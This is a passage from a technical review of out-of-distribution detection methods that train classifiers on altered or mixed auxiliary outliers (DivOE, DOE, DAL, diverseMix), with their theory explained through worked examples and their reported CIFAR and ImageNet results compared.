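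DivOE's loss, as printed, adds an average over the unchanged outliers to an average over the altered ones, whereas outlier exposure uses a single average. If the code follows this formula with the same weight $\lambda$, DivOE penalises outliers twice as heavily in total, and some of its gain may come from that. The runs with noise should share this advantage, so they are also a fairer baseline than outlier exposure.

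To test the premise that real pools lack informative outliers, Zhu and colleagues built pools from the images that POEM's score placed furthest from the boundary. With 5,000 such images and CIFAR-10 as the known data, FPR95 was 31.3% for outlier exposure, 29.0% for NTOM, 27.4% for POEM and 21.0% for DivOE. In a separate experiment on reduced pools, which did not single out the easiest images, DivOE led outlier exposure by less than a point at 5,000 images (14.4% against 15.2%). These results fit the premise well, because DivOE seems to help most when a pool lacks hard outliers, and a small pool alone does not give it a large lead.

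The five gradient steps raise the time for one training iteration on CIFAR-100 from 0.22 to 0.57 seconds. POEM takes 0.79 seconds. A single gradient step takes 0.41 seconds and gives an FPR95 of 25.6%, so it achieves most of the improvement in less time.

### Combining DivOE with other methods

Because DivOE changes the outliers after a batch has been filled, it can follow any selection rule. It can also be used with DOE, short for distributional-agnostic outlier exposure, which changes the network's weights instead of the images. The table gives FPR95 before and after adding DivOE:

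| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy loss, random outliers | 18.15% → 16.03% | 27.86% → 24.71% |
| NTOM | 17.76% → 15.30% | 27.58% → 25.97% |
| POEM | 17.81% → 15.22% | 26.50% → 25.05% |
| DOE | 7.39% → 6.51% | 30.69% → 20.26% |

The choice of outliers matters little once DivOE is added. The first three rows all use the energy loss, and on CIFAR-100 random outliers do slightly better than those chosen by NTOM and POEM. Gradient steps seem to provide much of the same benefit as selecting outliers by difficulty, which makes sense if both mainly supply harder outliers.

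Adding DivOE to MixOE made detection worse, increasing FPR95 from 13.3% to 14.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.5% to 36.7% on CIFAR-100. These results appear only in the appendix, while the main text describes the gains from combining methods as consistent.

DOE comes from Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*. At each training step, it looks for a small change to the weights that makes the network handle the outliers especially badly, then trains the network to do better under that change. This works like transforming the outliers, because for a layer with weights $W$ and input $z$,

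$$\big[W(I+\alpha A)\big]z = W\big[(I+\alpha A)z\big]$$

The left side changes the weights by a matrix $A$ and the right side changes the input, but both give the same layer output. Wang, Ye and colleagues extend the result to a whole network by assuming that every weight matrix is invertible, which cannot hold when layers differ in width. They also assume that the implied new inputs are still outliers.

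In the DOE paper's own experiments on CIFAR-100, DOE reduced FPR95 from 45.7%, the result for outlier exposure with MSP, to 25.4%. Nearly half of that reduction came from using the largest logit as the score, since outlier exposure with the same score reached 36.0%. The paper's averages over five runs also imply about 29.3% for DOE, close to the 30.7% that Zhu and colleagues measured on a slightly different set of test collections.

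Wang, Ye and colleagues also tested adding signed gradient perturbations directly to every outlier image. AUROC rose from 87.6% to 90.5%, but FPR95 barely changed, at 45.2%. They concluded that additive noise is too simple to cover the variety of unseen data. DivOE got better results with half of each batch altered, which suggests that keeping some original outliers is important.

In the detailed results, nearly 80% of the large gain from adding DivOE to DOE on CIFAR-100 comes from iSUN and resized LSUN. DOE accepted 26.4% of the iSUN images and 18.4% of the resized LSUN images, while the combination accepted less than 1% of each. Plain outlier exposure had already rejected almost all of both, so DivOE mostly repaired a weakness that DOE had introduced. The combination's accuracy, at 71.4%, was also 4 points below that of outlier exposure.

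Even plain outlier exposure performed very differently in the two papers. It accepted 48.4% of iSUN images in Wang, Ye and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments and about 0.1% in Zhu and colleagues', although both used the same pool, network design and number of fine-tuning epochs. One possible explanation is that the two groups resized the images differently.

### Later work on altered outliers

*RODEO* (2025) returns to the original purpose of adversarial perturbations, resistance to attack. It trains detectors with outliers from several sources and tests each detector on clean images and on images altered with gradient steps. For brain scans, outliers adapted to the task gave a detection score of 76.3 on clean images and 68.4 under attack, while ImageNet photographs gave 69.3 and 0.0. For CIFAR-10, the two sources were within a point of each other in both tests. A general pool of outliers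 seems adequate when the known data are everyday photographs but much less so for medical images, where DivOE's starting points would also be far from the known classes.

Other recent papers either don't modify the outlier images or don't use them. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) generates virtual outliers with gradient-guided sampling, because relying on natural ones limits where outlier exposure can be used. It still describes finding diverse and representative outliers as a key challenge. Shen and colleagues argue that work on constructing outliers and penalising the network's outputs has neglected the information in the network's features.

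In the analysis behind AOE's softened targets, Wan and colleagues find that flattening the classifier's predictions on outliers at first widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but too much flattening narrows it. This problem may especially affect DivOE, because it seeks out the images whose predictions are furthest from uniform and then trains the classifier to flatten those predictions.

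## The case for training on the worst nearby distribution

DivOE limits how far each pixel can move, and developers have to find a good limit by experiment. In Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning (DAL), also published in 2023, Wang and colleagues start from a theorem about the distance between the auxiliary outliers and the real novelties. DAL trains the classifier on the worst distribution of outliers within a chosen distance of the auxiliary ones. A classifier that performs well on the worst distribution should also perform well on every other distribution in that range.

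### The cost of moving probability mass

The theorem measures distance by the cost of turning one distribution into another. A transport plan says how much probability to move from each point $x$ to each point $x'$. If moving one unit of probability from $x$ to $x'$ costs $c(x,x')$, the Wasserstein distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[c(x,x')\big]$$

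Here $\Pi(P,Q)$ is the set of plans that turn $P$ into $Q$. Wang and colleagues use the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, as the cost.

Suppose $P$ has half its probability at 0 and half at 2, while $Q$ has half at 1 and half at 5. Moving the probability at 0 to 1 and the probability at 2 to 5 gives an average move of $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times3=2$. Moving 0 to 5 and 2 to 1 gives an average of 3, so the distance is the smaller value, 2.

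### How distance weakens the guarantee for outlier exposure

Let $R_{\text{in}}(w)$ be the expected classification loss on ID data for a network with weights $w$. Let $R_{\text{aux}}(w)$ and $R_{\text{real}}(w)$ be its expected uniform penalty on auxiliary outliers and on real novelties. If outlier exposure produces the weights $\hat w$, then with high probability

$$R_{\text{in}}(\hat w)+\lambda R_{\text{real}}(\hat w)\;\le\;\min_w\big[R_{\text{in}}(w)+\lambda R_{\text{aux}}(w)\big]+\lambda L\,W(D_{\text{aux}},D_{\text{real}})+\text{sampling error}$$

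The penalty can change by at most $L$ when an input moves by one unit. $W$ is the smallest average distance needed to move the auxiliary outliers onto the real novelties, so the average penalty is at most $LW$ higher on the novelties than on the outliers. Under further conditions on the network, the sampling error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of images.

Nobody can use this bound to predict a detector's performance, because $W$ depends on unseen novelties. The bound limits the penalty on novelties, but a low penalty does not guarantee a low FPR95. It is useful mainly for identifying a quantity to reduce.

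### The worst distribution within a radius

DAL considers every distribution $Q$ within a distance $\rho$ of the auxiliary outliers, a set that mathematicians call a Wasserstein ball. It then minimises the loss for the worst of them:

$$\min_w\Big[R_{\text{in}}(w)+\lambda\sup_{W(Q,D_{\text{aux}})\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,\ell_{\text{unif}}(x)\Big]$$

In the new guarantee, the distance term falls from $\lambda LW$ to $\lambda L\max(W-\rho,0)$. The proof uses a mixture of auxiliary outliers and real novelties. If $W=10$ and $\rho=3$, a mixture with 30% real novelties is 3 from the auxiliary distribution and 7 from the real novelties. The mixture lies inside the ball, so its average penalty can't exceed the worst case that DAL trains on. Moving the remaining 7 units from the mixture to the real novelties adds at most $7L$ to the average penalty. Once $\rho$ reaches $W$, the real novelties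 lie inside the ball and the distance term is zero.

The drawback of this reduction is that the guarantee now starts from the best achievable worst-case loss instead of the best achievable loss on auxiliary outliers. A larger ball contains every distribution in a smaller one, so a network's worst-case loss can only stay the same or increase as $\rho$ grows. This holds for every network, so the best achievable worst-case loss can't decrease either.

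The two effects can cancel, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let the penalty at $x$ be $0.2x$, and place three auxiliary outliers at 1, 2 and 6. Their average penalty is 0.6. With $\rho=3$, an adversary can move each outlier 3 units to the right, to 4, 5 and 9, which raises the average penalty to 1.2. Because the radius limits only the average movement, the adversary could instead move just the last outlier, from 6 to 15. Either way, the worst case adds $0.2\times3=0.6$ to the average penalty. The distance term falls by the same amount (both before multiplying by $\lambda$), so for this penalty the larger radius brings no improvement.

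DAL can improve on outlier exposure when training could produce different networks. Suppose a steep classifier has an average penalty of 1.0 on the auxiliary outliers and a slope of 0.2, while a flat one has a penalty of 1.2 and a slope of 0.1. If they do equally well on ID data, outlier exposure selects the steep classifier. With $\rho=3$, the worst-case penalty is 1.6 for the steep classifier and 1.5 for the flat one, so DAL selects the flat one. The flat classifier is better if the real novelties lie 3 units away in the direction that raises the penalty, but worse if they look just like the auxiliary outliers.

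Wang and colleagues chose a Wasserstein ball partly because balls based on f-divergences, another common family of measures, contain only distributions over the existing images. An adversary in such a ball could reweight the outliers but couldn't create new ones, so the method would be much like selecting hard outliers.

### From distributions to individual examples

A computer can't search every distribution in the ball directly. An existing duality theorem replaces that search with a separate one for each of the $m$ auxiliary outliers:

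$$\sup_{W(Q,\hat D_{\text{aux}})\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,\ell_{\text{unif}}(x)=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sup_{x'}\big[\ell_{\text{unif}}(x')-\gamma\,c(x',x_i)\big]\Big\}$$

Here $\hat D_{\text{aux}}$ is the sample of $m$ outliers, and $\gamma$ is the weight on each unit of movement. Each outlier moves to the point that maximizes the penalty minus the weighted movement. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) describes the same trade-off as a way to construct a worst-case distribution by moving the original examples with an adversarial map.

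In the linear example, if $\gamma<0.2$, the gain from moving an outlier grows without limit as it moves farther, so the right-hand side is infinite. If $\gamma\geq0.2$, moving an outlier brings no gain, and the right-hand side is $3\gamma$ plus the original average of 0.6. The minimum is at $\gamma=0.2$, which adds $3\times0.2=0.6$ to the original average, as before.

### How DAL trains a classifier

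DAL perturbs the feature vector $e(x)$ from the last layer before the classifier, where DivOE alters the image. On CIFAR, each training step works as follows:

1. Draw 128 known images and 256 auxiliary outliers.
2. For each outlier, start a perturbation $p$ of its features from very small random noise.
3. Update $p$ ten times by gradient ascent, with a step size $s$ of 1.
4. Adjust the price $\gamma$ according to the average size of the perturbations.
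5. Train the network on the known images and the perturbed outlier features.

The updates for the perturbation and the price are

$$p\leftarrow p+s\,\nabla_p\Big[\ell_{\text{unif}}\big(h(e(x)+p)\big)-\gamma\lVert p\rVert_1\Big],\qquad \gamma\leftarrow\gamma-\beta\big(\rho-\overline{\lVert p\rVert_1}\big)$$

where $h$ is the final layer and the bar denotes an average over the outliers in the batch. After each update, DAL restricts $\gamma$ to between 0 and a maximum, which is 10 for CIFAR. With $\rho=10$ and $\beta=0.01$, the values for CIFAR-10, an average perturbation of 14 raises $\gamma$ by 0.04 and an average of 6 lowers it by the same amount.

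Because of the L1 penalty, moving a feature further from its starting value is worthwhile only if it raises the outlier loss by more than $\gamma$ per unit. An outlier that the classifier already rejects has a small gradient, so the search is unlikely to move it far, whereas DivOE would still move it.

The search takes little compute because its gradients pass through only the final layer. Wang and colleagues report that an epoch takes half as long as with DOE, which perturbs the network's weights.

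The algorithm's printed formula for restricting $\gamma$ needs to be corrected before use. It takes the maximum of the new value and $\gamma_{\max}$, then the minimum of that result and 0, which always gives 0 and removes the penalty. The text gives the intended range correctly.

### Where the theory and the algorithm differ

The theorem assumes that the distance between two inputs is fixed, but DAL measures it in a feature space that changes as the network learns. Suppose training doubles every feature and halves the weights of the final layer. All predictions stay the same, but a perturbation of size 10 now changes the logits half as much as before. The network can therefore become less sensitive to the perturbations without changing its output for any image.

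Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies only in the feature space. A perturbed feature vector may not correspond to any possible image, and the real novelties may lie outside the ball.

Freezing the features avoids the problem of changing distances. When Wang and colleagues did this and trained only the final layer on CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 50.1% for outlier exposure and 43.4% for DAL. When they trained the whole network, the figures were 43.1% and 29.7%. DAL therefore still helps in the setting that best matches the theory, but its advantage there is about half as large.

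A large ball creates a different problem, because it may contain the known data. The uniform penalty is highest where the classifier is most confident, so an adversary with a large enough radius will move the outliers onto the known classes. In a ten-class problem, if the outliers completely overlapped the known data and had equal weight, the best prediction would be 55% for the correct class and 5% for each of the others. The classifier would then give known data and perturbed outliers the same score.

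The experiments on CIFAR-10 show a sudden failure of this kind. With the other settings at their defaults, FPR95 was as follows:

| Radius $\rho$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 2.9% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 95.5% |

Wang and colleagues tried 48 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma_{\max}$ with a radius of 100, and FPR95 was above 73% in all of them. At the default radius of 10, training also failed if $\gamma$ changed too quickly. With $\gamma_{\max}=10$, raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5 increased FPR95 from 2.6% to 67.5%.

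The results for small radii are harder to reconcile with the theory. A radius of 0.01 allows almost no movement, so DAL should perform much like outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, with one choice of the other settings, every radius from 0.01 to 10 gave an FPR95 of about 31% or 32%, while outlier exposure with the same number of epochs gave 37.4%. The gap at small radii may arise because the algorithm doesn't keep the perturbations within the stated radius, since it adjusts $\gamma$ only once per batch and caps its value. Wang and colleagues don't report the average size of the perturbations, so we can't check this.

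### Results against outlier exposure

The main experiments used 80 Million Tiny Images as the pool. Average FPR95 over five test collections was as follows:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, 10 epochs | 4.67% | 43.14% |
| Outlier exposure, 50 epochs | 3.07% | 37.35% |
| Energy loss, random outliers | 3.46% | 36.28% |
| ATOM | 2.84% | 37.84% |
| POEM | 2.81% | 34.77% |
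| DOE | 3.97% | 40.95% |
| DAL, 50 epochs | 2.68% | 29.68% |

The main comparison is with outlier exposure trained for ten epochs, which DAL beats by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 on CIFAR-100. Training outlier exposure for as long as DAL provides 80% of the first gain and 43% of the second, which reduces DAL's lead to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 lead is still much larger than the variation between random seeds, as DAL's FPR95 on that dataset had a standard deviation of 0.3 points over five runs.

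Another experiment varies the number of gradient steps in the worst-case search. With no steps, which leaves only the tiny starting noise, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 36.5%. It was 34.1% with one step, 30.4% with ten and 31.7% with 200. The search therefore lowers FPR95 by about 6 points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it lowers it by about 0.7.

Part of DAL's remaining advantage depends on which familiarity score is used. Wang and colleagues also tested ASH, which discards many of the network's internal activations before computing a score. With ASH, outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 33.8% on CIFAR-100 and DAL had 29.7%, a gap of 4.1 points even though outlier exposure had trained for only ten epochs. DAL's FPR95 was almost the same with MSP, energy and ASH, but much worse with two scores based on distances in feature space (50.5% with KNN and above 95% with Mahalanobis).

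The improvement on CIFAR-100 is also uneven across the test collections:

| Test novelties | Outlier exposure | DAL |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 46.7% | 19.4% |
| LSUN scenes | 16.3% | 16.1% |
| iSUN scenes | 48.0% | 26.1% |
| Textures | 50.4% | 37.6% |
| Places365 scenes | 54.3% | 49.4% |

SVHN and iSUN account for nearly three quarters of the gain. This is consistent with the theory, since a wider ball should help most with novelties that the pool represents poorly. The obvious way to test this explanation would be to estimate the distance from the pool to each collection, but Wang and colleagues don't do so.

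To test near novelties, Wang and colleagues gave CIFAR-100 images to a CIFAR-10 classifier. FPR95 was 25.5% for DAL, 29.4% for outlier exposure, 29.8% for DOE and 35.1% for POEM. AUROC was almost the same for DAL (94.3%) and outlier exposure (94.2%), so most of the benefit is near the threshold. The test images may also be more familiar than they seem, because CIFAR-100's images come from Tiny Images, the source of the auxiliary outliers. Wang and colleagues mention removing only images whose labels match the known classes, so the auxiliary pool may well contain images very similar to the test novelties.

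On ImageNet, DAL used a radius of 0.1, a hundredth of the CIFAR value. Its average FPR95 was 46.6%, worse than POEM's 44.9% and DOE's 41.9%, although the text describes DAL as the best method. Its lead over outlier exposure is unclear because of an apparent misprint. The table lists 52.6% as outlier exposure's result on SUN, a scene dataset, and also as its average, but the four printed results average 47.9%. DAL's lead is therefore either 6.0 or 1.4 points. With ASH, DAL improved to 31.7%, but the paper has no ImageNet result for outlier exposure with ASH.

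### An independent test in 2026

Wan and colleagues tested DAL again as a baseline for AOE, their method with softened targets. They trained every method for 100 epochs with a different network. The pool was a set of 597 ImageNet classes for CIFAR and 800 classes for ImageNet-200, the 200-class version of ImageNet. The results, as FPR95, are much less favourable to DAL:

| Known classes | Novelties | Outlier exposure | DAL |
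|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 19.8% | 20.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 13.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 30.7% | 35.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 54.8% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 52.6% | 51.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 35.2% | 35.8% |

DAL clearly beats outlier exposure only for far novelties on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it is worse for both near and far novelties and reduces ordinary accuracy from 94.6% to 93.0%. The pool, network and test collections all differ from those in the original experiments, so we can't tell which change matters most.

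The two-classifier example suggests one explanation for the results on near novelties. Half of the near-novelty collections for CIFAR consist of Tiny-ImageNet photographs, which come from the same source as the pool. If the real novelties already resemble the auxiliary outliers, preparing for more distant distributions makes the classifier's task harder without much benefit. This doesn't explain the poor result for far novelties on CIFAR-10.

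The uniform target may also be too strict for perturbed outliers. When Wan and colleagues combined DAL with AOE's softened targets, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell from 35.3% to 32.2% for near novelties and from 47.3% to 41.6% for far ones.

### Later robust and feature-space methods

Training on the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball has a more general weakness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), who study it as a defence against adversarial attacks in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that it still overfits because it ignores statistical error, the difference between the training sample and the distribution behind it. To fix this, they use the Wasserstein distance for adversarial changes and the Kullback–Leibler divergence for statistical error. DAL's bound includes a term for sampling error, but its training objective doesn't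 correct for it. That probably matters less with a pool of 80 million images than with a small one.

Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, create outliers using Sinkhorn transport, a smoothed version of optimal transport. They start from known data instead of an auxiliary pool and score each candidate feature vector $z$ by

$$E(z)=-\varepsilon\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-d(z,z_i)/\varepsilon}$$

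where $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the features of known examples and $d$ is the cost of moving between two points. This is a soft version of the distance to the nearest known example. If there are two known examples, at distances 1 and 3 from $z$, the score is 1.57 with $\varepsilon=1$ and 1.07 with $\varepsilon=0.1$.

Sun and Liu's method picks known examples that already have high scores and adds random noise to their features. It keeps candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, provided they still point in roughly the same direction as a reference vector for the original class. A generator then turns the highest-scoring candidate into an image or a time series. They add the condition on direction because a candidate in a sparse region may be meaningless or belong to another known class. DAL has no equivalent check and relies on the radius to keep outliers away from the known classes.

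The link between this method and robust optimisation is fairly loose. The score appears in the dual of the Sinkhorn problem, but as an average over the starting distribution. It doesn't depend on the classifier's loss, so the method can choose a candidate that the classifier already rejects. Sun and Liu say that their algorithm does not solve a robust optimisation problem for a particular task.

Other methods try to control where artificial features fall. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) warns that such features can overlap with normal data when the feature space separates the two poorly. It creates outliers along directions in which the known features vary little, and aims for ones that are separable from known data but not trivially easy to reject. *VMF-GOS* (2026) samples outliers from a low-probability ring around the known features, with equal numbers for common and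 rare classes. Neither method uses an auxiliary pool.

Shen and colleagues leave the auxiliary outliers unchanged and use them to learn a better feature space. On ImageNet, their score based on two reconstruction errors gave an FPR95 of 36.3%, compared with 61.9% for outlier exposure. Much of this benefit remained when they froze the network and learned only the two sets of directions, which gave an FPR95 of 46.8%.

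They did not compare their method with DAL. The method's advantage is also less clear when the known classes and the outlier pool come from the same collection. With 100 ImageNet classes as known data and 800 others as outliers, it had a lower FPR95 than outlier exposure (63.6% versus 69.2%), but also a lower AUROC (80.8% versus 85.8%).

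## The case for mixing outliers with each other

DAL moves outliers only a limited distance from where they start, so it may not help much if the pool lacks whole kinds of object. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2024) addresses this lack of variety. Its method, diverseMix, overlays pairs of outliers to create images unlike either original. MixOE also overlays images, but always includes a known image in the blend.

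Yao and colleagues define diversity as the range of semantic classes that a set of outliers covers. One set is more diverse than another if it covers all the same classes and at least one more. For example, a pool of animals, vehicles and furniture is more diverse than a pool of animals and vehicles. Unlike the distance between neighbours that Jiang and colleagues use, this definition doesn't express diversity as a number. It also can't rank a pool of animals against a pool of furniture, because neither covers all the other's classes.

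### An error bound with a term for missing outliers

The theory treats a detector $h$ as a function that outputs 1 for familiar inputs and 0 for unfamiliar ones. Its error is the probability of a wrong answer on test data, which mix ID data with real novelties. Let $\mathcal{H}^*_{\text{aux}}$ be the set of detectors with the lowest possible error on the training distribution, which mixes ID data with auxiliary outliers, and let $h^*_{\text{ood}}$ be a detector with the lowest possible error on the test distribution. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

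$$\text{error}(h)\;\le\;\hat\epsilon(h)+\epsilon_{\text{red}}+\sup_{g\in\mathcal{H}^*_{\text{aux}}}\epsilon_{\text{test}}(g,h^*_{\text{ood}})+\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{H})+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}}+\beta$$

The terms on the right are:

- $\hat\epsilon(h)$, the empirical error, is the share of training examples that the detector gets wrong.
- $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, the reducible error, measures how much the detector disagrees with an ideal one for the training data, giving more weight to inputs whose frequency differs between training and testing.
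- The supremum is the distribution shift error. Of all the detectors that are ideal for the training data, it takes the one that disagrees most often with $h^*_{\text{ood}}$ on test data.
- $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{H})$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily the available detectors can fit random labels.
- The square root allows for sampling error with $M$ training examples.
- $\beta$ is a constant that depends on the errors of the ideal detectors.

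Yao and colleagues assume that training makes the empirical and reducible errors small, which leaves the distribution shift error as the main target. Suppose a larger set of outliers contains the original one. A detector that correctly handles everything in the larger set also handles everything in the original, so

$$\mathcal{H}^*_{\text{div}}\subseteq\mathcal{H}^*_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\mathcal{H}^*_{\text{div}}$ contains the ideal detectors for the larger set. Adding outliers can only remove detectors from consideration, so the worst remaining one can't be worse than before.

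### What the bound can and can't compare

A one-dimensional example shows how this works. Let the inputs be numbers from 0 to 10, with known data between 4 and 6 and real novelties spread evenly over the rest. Each detector accepts a single interval. The original outliers lie between 1 and 2, and the table shows the effect of adding a further group:

| Added outliers | Worst ideal detector accepts | Novelties accepted |
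|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 10 | 75% |
| 0 to 1 | 2 to 10 | 75% |
| 8 to 10 | 2 to 8 | 50% |
| 3 to 4 | 4 to 10 | 50% |

No addition makes the worst case worse, but adding the group from 0 to 1 doesn't improve it either. Any interval that includes the known data and excludes the original outliers already excludes that group. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the bound will not rise.

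Reducing the upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee a lower error. Training on the original outliers might produce a detector that accepts 3 to 7, which lets in 25% of novelties. Adding the group from 8 to 10 might produce one that accepts 3 to 8, which lets in 37.5%, even though the addition lowers the worst case from 75% to 50%.

The theorem also doesn't rank the last two rows, because neither enlarged set contains the other. Filling a batch of fixed size always involves this kind of comparison, so the theorem doesn't show that DOS should beat NTOM, or that 64 varied outliers are better than 64 hard ones.

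The proof works whenever one region contains another, regardless of semantic classes. It applies equally if the new outliers are more lynxes that look especially like cats, so it supports adding hard outliers as much as adding varied ones.

The proof also assumes that some detector can handle all the regions at once. Suppose instead that each detector has a single threshold and accepts everything on one side of it. With outliers only between 1 and 2, the ideal detectors accept everything above a threshold between 2 and 4. If we add four times as many outliers between 8 and 10, no single threshold can exclude both groups while accepting the normal data between them. The best compromise is to accept everything below a threshold between 6 and 8, including all the original outliers. The proof fails because the ideal detectors for the larger set are no longer among those for the smaller one.

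Yao and colleagues deal with this by considering ReLU networks up to $n+4$ units wide for inputs with $n$ dimensions. Deep networks of that width can approximate almost any function. But if the network can represent any detector, one of the ideal detectors for the training data accepts everything except what it must reject in training. The distribution shift error then equals the share of test inputs that are novelties outside the outliers' region. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for novelties that the outliers don't cover. Outlier exposure often helps with such novelties, as when training on ordinary photographs improved the rejection of emojis, so the bound leaves out much of what makes the method work.

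Varied outliers can also have a drawback not covered by the theorem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with and without outliers from 597 ImageNet classes. Outlier exposure made the classifier less accurate on known objects whose appearance had changed, which the paper attributes to training for high uncertainty on a diverse outlier set. It improved detection on most novelty datasets, but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look very different from photographs.

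### When a blend of outliers looks familiar

Mixing fits the theorem because the blending weight can be 0 or 1, so the set of possible blends includes all the original outliers. Yao and colleagues conclude that training on blends can't raise the bound. Their conclusion requires every blend to be an outlier too, but in the one-dimensional example, an even blend of outliers at 1.5 and 9 falls at 5.25, among the known data.

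*MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (Guo, Mao and Zhang, 2018), which Yao and colleagues cite, calls this problem manifold intrusion and shows equal blends of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 that look like an 8. Ordinary mixup labels such a blend as half 1 and half 5, which contradicts the label of a real 8, so no classifier can fit both labels. If the known class were 8 and the outliers were 1s and 5s, diverseMix would train the classifier to reject such a blend.

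Guo and colleagues found that mixup with a badly chosen $\alpha$ reduced performance on a fifth of CIFAR-100, and they suspect that intrusion causes much of this harm. Their alternative, AdaMixUp, uses an additional network to learn blending ratios that avoid intrusion, but DiverseMix has no equivalent check.

The risk that a mix of two outliers will resemble a known class is probably lower with photographs, since an armchair overlaid on a lorry rarely looks like a cat. In the main CIFAR experiments, diverseMix had an accuracy of 94.2% on CIFAR-10 and 74.6% on CIFAR-100, against 94.4% and 74.1% for classifiers trained without outliers. Its accuracy would probably have been lower if the mixed images had often resembled the known classes.

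But these blends look like double exposures, as MixOE's do, so adding them barely increases the share of real novelties that fall inside the training region. If mixing helps, it is more likely because of how the network generalises from the blends, which the theorem doesn't describe.

### How diverseMix chooses the blend

DiverseMix mixes each batch as follows:

1. Draw equal numbers of known images and outliers.
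2. Compute every outlier's familiarity score with the current classifier.
3. Shuffle a copy of the outliers to give each one a partner.
4. Turn the two scores in each pair into weights with a softmax.
5. Use those weights to draw a blending ratio, and overlay the two images.
6. Train on the known images and the blended outliers.

The main experiments use the energy margin loss and the negative energy as the score. For outliers $x_i$ and $x_j$ with scores $S_i$ and $S_j$, the weights are

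$$\hat{s}_i=\frac{e^{S_i/T}}{e^{S_i/T}+e^{S_j/T}},\qquad \hat{s}_j=1-\hat{s}_i$$

and the blend is

$$\hat{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \lambda\sim\text{Beta}(\hat{s}_i\alpha,\;\hat{s}_j\alpha)$$

Because the weights sum to 1, the average value of $\lambda$ is $\hat{s}_i$. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how widely $\lambda$ varies around that average, and the temperature $T$ controls how strongly score differences affect the weights.

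Suppose a classifier trained to recognise cats gives a lynx a score of 12 and a van a score of 10, with $T=2$ and $\alpha=4$ (invented values). The weights are 0.73 for the lynx and 0.27 for the van, so $\lambda$ is drawn from a $\text{Beta}(2.92, 1.08)$ distribution. The lynx makes up 73% of the blend on average, and the van makes up more than half in only about 15% of draws. If $\lambda=0.8$, a pixel with brightness 0.9 in the lynx image and 0.4 in the van image becomes $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.4=0.80$. If the scores were equal, the distribution would be $\text{Beta}(2,2)$, and each image would make up half the blend on average.

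Yao and colleagues justify the weighting by treating a high familiarity score as a sign that an outlier is new to the classifier, since training lowers the scores of outliers it has already seen. But a lynx may also score highly because it resembles a cat, even if the classifier has seen many lynxes. Outliers with high scores are informative by definition, so diverseMix also favors informative outliers, although its theory is about diversity.

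The temperature controls the balance between the two. With $T=0.5$, the weights in the example become 0.98 and 0.02, so the average blend is almost entirely lynx. At low temperatures, diverseMix does little mixing and comes close to selecting the harder outlier from each pair.

### Results on CIFAR

With ImageNet-RC as the pool, average FPR95 over six test collections was as follows:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
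|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 9.66% | 19.54% |
| Energy loss, random outliers | 4.62% | 19.25% |
| NTOM | 4.00% | 18.77% |
| POEM | 2.54% | 15.14% |
| MixOE | 14.54% | 27.71% |
| DivOE | 11.41% | 18.91% |
| diverseMix | 1.92% | 8.51% |

DiverseMix has the lowest FPR95 on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it leads POEM by 0.62 points, which is close to the standard deviation of 0.56 that Ming and colleagues reported for POEM over five runs. Its 6.6-point lead on CIFAR-100 is well beyond POEM's standard deviation of 1.2. AUROC differs much less, at 99.42% for diverseMix and 99.40% for POEM on CIFAR-10, and 98.24% and 97.79% on CIFAR-100.

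The POEM figures come from Ming and colleagues, so the lead over POEM may partly reflect different experimental conditions. In Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, which used the same pool but borderless LSUN images, POEM reached 6.9% and DOS 3.2%, both better than diverseMix's 8.5%. Yao and colleagues discuss DOS but don't include it in their main comparison.

### How much of the gain comes from mixing

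A separate ablation changes only the treatment of the outliers:

| Treatment of outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 5.43% | 16.30% |
| CutMix | 5.76% | 15.95% |
| Ordinary mixup | 4.00% | 12.56% |
| diverseMix | 1.92% | 8.51% |

The run without mixing uses the energy loss with random outliers, so it should match the main table's row for that method. But its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is 16.30%, compared with 19.25% in the main table. That row is identical to one published by Ming and colleagues, including the classification accuracy of 72.39%. Ming and colleagues used batches of 64 and an outlier loss weight of 0.1, while Yao and colleagues used batches of 128 and a weight of 0.01 in their own runs. These settings probably explain the difference.

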